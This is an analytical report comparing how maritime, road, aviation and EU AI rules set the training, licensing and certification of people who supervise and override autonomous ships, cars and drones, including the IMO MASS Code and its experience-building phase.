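Remote operators and crew who manage the ship's operation should be able to interpret the system's output, supervise the system, verify its decisions and override it. They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome. Nobody can meet that standard literally, because every takeover carries some risk. A later clause makes it more reasonable by requiring that people get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take over.

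The Code does not define "ample". In the earlier crossing example, "ample" meant an alert more than nine minutes before the collision. A company could put a figure like this in its concept of operations, the document that describes how people and automation will run the ship. The flag state could then check the figure against tests.

Some of the design clauses would make supervision easier. An autonomous system should detect whether it is within its operating limits, and an alert might sound when a critical system is about to exceed them, much as Rødseth proposed for constrained autonomy. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Remote operators should help test the systems in realistic situations before certification. In the MUNIN trials, participants discovered that some alarms came too late to be useful.

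### Seafaring qualifications for work ashore

The Code's central training clause covers remote operators "at any level of responsibility". They should have qualifications at a level "not less than" STCW requires, and then complete additional training in remote operations. This training includes learning how the centre's and the ship's systems work, demonstrating that they can do the job, and becoming familiar with each ship the company assigns them to. They should also join the ship's emergency drills where appropriate.

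Under an earlier, weaker clause, a flag state "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for jobs in a remote operations centre. The flag state can therefore decide whether to use the standards that define the minimum level set by the stronger clause. Even that clause does not name a certificate, so one flag state could insist on a master's certificate and another could accept a course ashore that it judged to be at the same level.

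Under its *RO Certification Framework*, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) accepts an STCW certificate, a British workboat code certificate or, after a conversion course, a senior fishing-vessel certificate for the management level of Britain's pilot scheme. A skipper who has never commanded a cargo ship could therefore qualify, which makes sense if the candidate will supervise small craft but would be harder to justify for a container ship.

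STCW was written for people serving aboard ships, so the Code includes a clause to extend STCW's watchkeeping rules ashore. The clause allows a flag state to treat the remote operations centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge or engine room. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that one delegation objected, arguing that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide this. The working group kept the clause, along with the one that makes the STCW standards optional.

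Officers have to revalidate their STCW certificates every five years, normally by showing recent service at sea. The Code also allows a flag state to count remote operation as equivalent to that service. This is fair to people who now work ashore, but an officer could keep a valid certificate for years without navigating by hand, and their skills could decay. The airline studies suggest that the mental skills of navigation would need separate practice.

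The Code sets no minimum length, syllabus or pass mark for the additional training, so another country could approve a course half as long as Britain's 40-hour minimum. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, an October 2026 article from IMarEST, the marine engineers' professional body, Liam Talbot raises a similar concern about the Code in general. He supports setting goals instead of prescribing technology, but warns that practice could fragment if every company, regulator and classification society interprets the goals separately.

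The IMO is also revising STCW. Williams (2025) wrote in *IMO Meeting Report* that the review stage ended in February 2025 after identifying over 500 gaps, which a revision stage would then address. A proposal for that stage in the papers of the Council of the EU shows how governments submit amendments. They identify the numbered gap, supply any evidence they have, and can estimate how much the change would add to seafarers' total training. Such an estimate could matter for remote operators, who would have to learn new skills on top of everything an officer already studies.

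### Certificates for ships and centres

The Code introduces a safety certificate for the ship and another for the remote operations centre. A flag state, or an organisation it recognises, issues both after a survey. The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The matters covered include equipment, communications and restrictions on the operation. The Code creates no equivalent certificate for individual remote operators.

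This leaves the flag state to decide what counts as proof of a person's competence. It might issue a new licence, endorse an existing one, or accept the company's training records. In any case, the company should keep records showing that it has the people its manning documents require.

The rules treat equipment and people differently after a software update. A major update may require an additional survey of the ship or the centre, and the company should re-evaluate its concept of operations. The training chapter has no matching provision. It requires familiarisation when a company assigns someone to a ship, but not when the ship's behaviour later changes. The update that delayed the cargo ship's turns could therefore lead to a new survey of the software without a retest of the supervisor. A careful company could provide for this through its safety management system, which should identify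 the training its staff need.

The systems should also record their decisions and any remote operation in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, and keep the data for at least 30 days. An employer could use the recordings to check whether a supervisor's interventions were necessary. But a supervisor who intervenes only three times a year will usually have made no interventions in a given 30 days, so an employer assessing competence would have to keep the relevant recordings for longer.

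A separate remote operation management company can run the centre instead of the shipping company, with its own safety management system and certificates. This could concentrate experience in firms that supervise many ships. But the shipping company would have to tell the other firm about every change to the automation, and that firm would have to tell the person on watch.

### What the IMO has postponed

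The Maritime Safety Committee agreed on three steps for training. The voluntary Code supplies general provisions. Guidance is to follow during an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will apply the Code and report what they learn. Binding standards are to come later "in an appropriate IMO instrument".

In May 2026 the committee agreed to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should operate. Governments are to send proposals to the committee's next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026). The working group's draft instructions for December include a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository.

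The design of the template will affect what the IMO can learn about competence. If companies report only accidents, the IMO will learn little about supervisors, because accidents are rare and have many causes. Reports of every takeover, with the time available, the time taken and the supervisor's background, could begin to show whether a master's certificate makes a difference. The committee has already heard calls to consider the competence needs of masters and remote operators. It also postponed a Saudi proposal to include human-automation interaction in the Code, and will consider it during the experience-building phase.

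Some governments worry about seafarers' jobs as well as their skills. The Cook Islands asked how the IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for large numbers of seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Other delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. A flag state without that expertise would struggle to judge whether a company's training course was good enough, although the Code depends on flag states to make such judgements.

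According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, work on a mandatory code will begin in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The Code would then be only voluntary for five and a half years. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, which would extend the voluntary period to at least nine and a half years. Many of the first remote supervisors would then gain most of their experience before any binding international standard for their job existed.

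Kei (2026) argues in *MASS Momentum* that technology is already outpacing the training of the people who work with it, and that the industry pays too little attention to how they will supervise and intervene. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society, which earns money by checking ships against standards. He offers no measurements, but his complaint fits the Code, which has much more detail on certifying a centre than on training the people who work there.

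### The US Coast Guard's instruction

The US Coast Guard issued guidance on 1 June 2026 in a work instruction for officers who oversee unmanned, autonomous and remotely controlled vessels. According to the National Law Review, the instruction expressly does not implement the MASS Code, although the Coast Guard regards the Code as a meaningful step.

Owners of unmanned vessels should notify the local Captain of the Port in advance and be ready to discuss their plans, including "operator training and qualifications". They should also explain how the vessel and its operator will comply with the collision regulations. Going by this summary, the owner has to describe the operator's qualifications but does not have to meet a new national standard for them. The local officer can take account of the risk, which may be much lower for a survey boat in an empty bay than for a tug in a busy harbour.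 But two officers could reach different conclusions about the same operator.

The instruction is stricter about vessels subject to Coast Guard inspection. The officer who approves the operation cannot set the crew below the minimum in federal law, however capable the shore centre is. The instruction also highlights the rule that every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". A shore centre that received video but no sound would have difficulty meeting that rule.

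### Drivers, test drivers and remote staff

Drivers are the largest group of supervisors, and road law requires the least of them. In Germany, Britain and the United States, someone who buys a car with SAE level 2 automation needs only an ordinary driving licence. No examiner checks whether they understand what the car can and cannot do, so they can supervise it without learning any of the 16 extra behaviours that Heikoop and colleagues counted.

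Level 3 automation changes a driver's duties but not the licence they need. Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the traffic while an approved system drives. They must stay alert enough to take back control without delay when the system requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that they should. Drivers therefore have to recognise some failures that the car does not report, again without specific training.

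Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate legal status, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits where they could control the vehicle but does not control it while an authorised system is driving. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is driving, but can become responsible again after a request to take over. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators, which are responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves most of the detail, including what operators must do about their staff, to secondary legislation. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

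Test drivers face more demanding rules than ordinary drivers because they supervise systems still in development. Under the California regulations in force in 2025, a test driver needed three years of licensed driving, an acceptable driving record and a training course from the company doing the testing. The company certified to the state that its drivers had completed the course. California therefore checked the driver's history itself but relied on the company for training on the automation. The Tempe operator had also passed such a course, so a rule requiring training would not have been enough to prevent that crash.

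Germany goes furthest in specifying the qualifications of remote staff. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, switch off the driving function and contact the passengers after the vehicle has stopped, but does not have to steer or watch continuously. Even so, the 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a driving licence, training from the manufacturer, and either a degree in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering or a state technician's qualification.

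German law treats remote driving as a different job from supervising. An ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 allows remote driving for a five-year trial period. Because a remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes from a control station, the ordinance requires an ordinary driving licence and training on the remote equipment. The distinction makes sense, although a company might want one person to do both jobs. That person would need the engineer's qualification to supervise and recent driving practice to drive remotely.

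In the United States, state laws differ on who counts as the driver. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law while the system is engaged, and deems the system itself to be licensed. No person needs a licence to supervise it. A 2025 law introduced state authorisation for companies that run commercial vehicles without a human driver. Texas therefore oversees the company and lets it decide what its remote staff must know.

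### From licensed pilots to operating companies

Aviation has the longest tradition of licensing people to supervise automation. An airline pilot needs a licence and, for a large aircraft, a rating for that type, and must pass regular simulator checks. The type rating accounts for the risk that a pilot who understands one aircraft's automation may misunderstand another's. Ordinary drivers have no equivalent, and their licences let them switch between makers' systems on the same day.

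The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks less of commercial drone pilots. To fly drones under 55 pounds, a remote pilot has to pass a written test of aeronautical knowledge and complete further training every two years, but doesn't have to take a practical flying test. This lighter standard is easier to justify because the rules normally require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, and limit where and how high it can fly.

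In August 2025 the FAA proposed a different arrangement for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight. Automation would do most of the flying, and the FAA would issue its permits and certificates to the operating company. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would have overall responsibility, and flight coordinators, who would monitor the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate, but the company would have to train these staff and make sure they could do the work.

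The proposal reflects how such drones operate. A flight coordinator may watch many aircraft and have no manual controls for any of them, so a pilot's test would examine skills the coordinator could not use. But the coordinator would still need to know when to send a drone home and when to leave it alone. Under the proposal, the FAA would rely on the company to teach and test that judgement.

### The EU's general duty

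Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a well-trained supervisor may still be unable to stop a system if the employer discourages it. The Act does not specify a licence or a syllabus, so an employer has to work out what is necessary for the particular system.

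The duty does not apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products.

Even then, Article 26 will not directly cover most of the supervisors discussed here. The Act largely leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment to the EU's existing laws for those products. When the EU adds new rules to those laws, it will have to take account of the Act's technical requirements, which include designing a system so that people can oversee it. Article 26's duty to choose competent people is in a different part of the Act and does not carry over in the same way. It can cover someone who oversees a high-risk system for managing road traffic, but not the driver of an automated car.

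### The case for each approach

Regimes that build on an existing licence assume that a supervisor has to judge the situation independently of the machine. Qualified officers did better than cadets in Chan's second experiment, which is some evidence for this. Licensing is also practical because examiners, medical standards and procedures for withdrawing a certificate already exist. A licence belongs to the person, who can take it to another employer and risks losing it by agreeing to unsafe work.

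Seafarers have expertise, but they also have an interest in this approach. An international transport workers' federation and a shipmasters' association supported Germany and others' *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) alongside four governments. The two organisations' members would benefit from rules that reserve remote work for qualified seafarers. The argument may still be right, but the IMO should test it, especially since navigators did not outperform gamers in the small study by Veitch and colleagues.

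The argument for engineering knowledge is strongest when the supervisor never takes the controls. A German technical supervisor has to interpret fault messages and decide whether a damaged vehicle can continue, and years of driving teach very little about either. But an engineering degree does not teach how a particular vehicle's software behaves, and an engineer may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a manoeuvre is safe in traffic. Germany also requires manufacturer training and a driving licence, which addresses both problems but leaves a much smaller pool of candidates. *CMOROC*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency of the competences that remote operators need, instead divides the knowledge among a team, with separate competence tables for navigators, engineers and system administrators.

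Relying on the company allows quick action. The company knows which software version is running, can retrain staff before an update and can watch how they behave on an ordinary shift. It also decides how many vehicles each person supervises and how long shifts last, which may matter more than any certificate. A regulator that licensed only individuals could miss all of this.

The weakness of this approach is that the company has to spend money on finding faults in its own operation. Uber, for example, seldom looked at its own recordings. Unless the regulator checks, a company's certificate shows only that the company is satisfied with its own staff. A regulator that relies on a company therefore needs access to its shift recordings and its records of training and takeovers, and has to inspect a random sample of them.

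A licence can show that a supervisor understands traffic at sea or on the road, technical training can show that they understand the system, and company records can show how they perform at work. A regulator has good reason to require all three when the supervisor may have to take over a ship in traffic. For a small drone over empty farmland, the company's training and records may be enough.

| Regime | Who counts as the supervisor | Prior licence | Additional training | Who certifies |
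|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code (voluntary) | A remote operator, with a master always responsible | Qualification at STCW level or above | Remote operations, the systems and the particular ship | Flag state certifies the ship and centre, and decides how to certify people |
| US Coast Guard instruction | The vessel's operator or crew | Existing manning law for inspected vessels | Owner explains the operator's training | Local Coast Guard officer reviews the operation |
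| Level 2 cars in Germany, Britain and the US | The driver | Ordinary driving licence | None | Licensing authority, for ordinary driving only |
| California test drivers (2025 rules) | The test driver | Three years of licensed driving | Testing company's course | Company certifies the training to the state |
| German technical supervisor (2022 ordinance) | A person who can approve manoeuvres or switch off the system | Driving licence, plus an engineering or technician's qualification | Manufacturer's course | The vehicle's keeper has to ensure that the person qualifies |
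| German remote driver | The person driving from a control station | Driving licence | Training in remote driving | The company provides the training under the ordinance |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | A user-in-charge, or a licensed operator if there is none | Driving licence for a user-in-charge | Largely left to secondary legislation | The government licenses the operator |
| US small drones | The remote pilot | None before the remote pilot certificate | Further training every two years | FAA, after a written test |
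| US drones beyond visual line of sight (2025 proposal) | An operations supervisor and flight coordinators | None | Set by the operating company | FAA approves the company, which qualifies its staff |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (postponed) | People whom the user of a high-risk system assigns to oversee it | None specified | Whatever is "necessary" | The organisation using the system |
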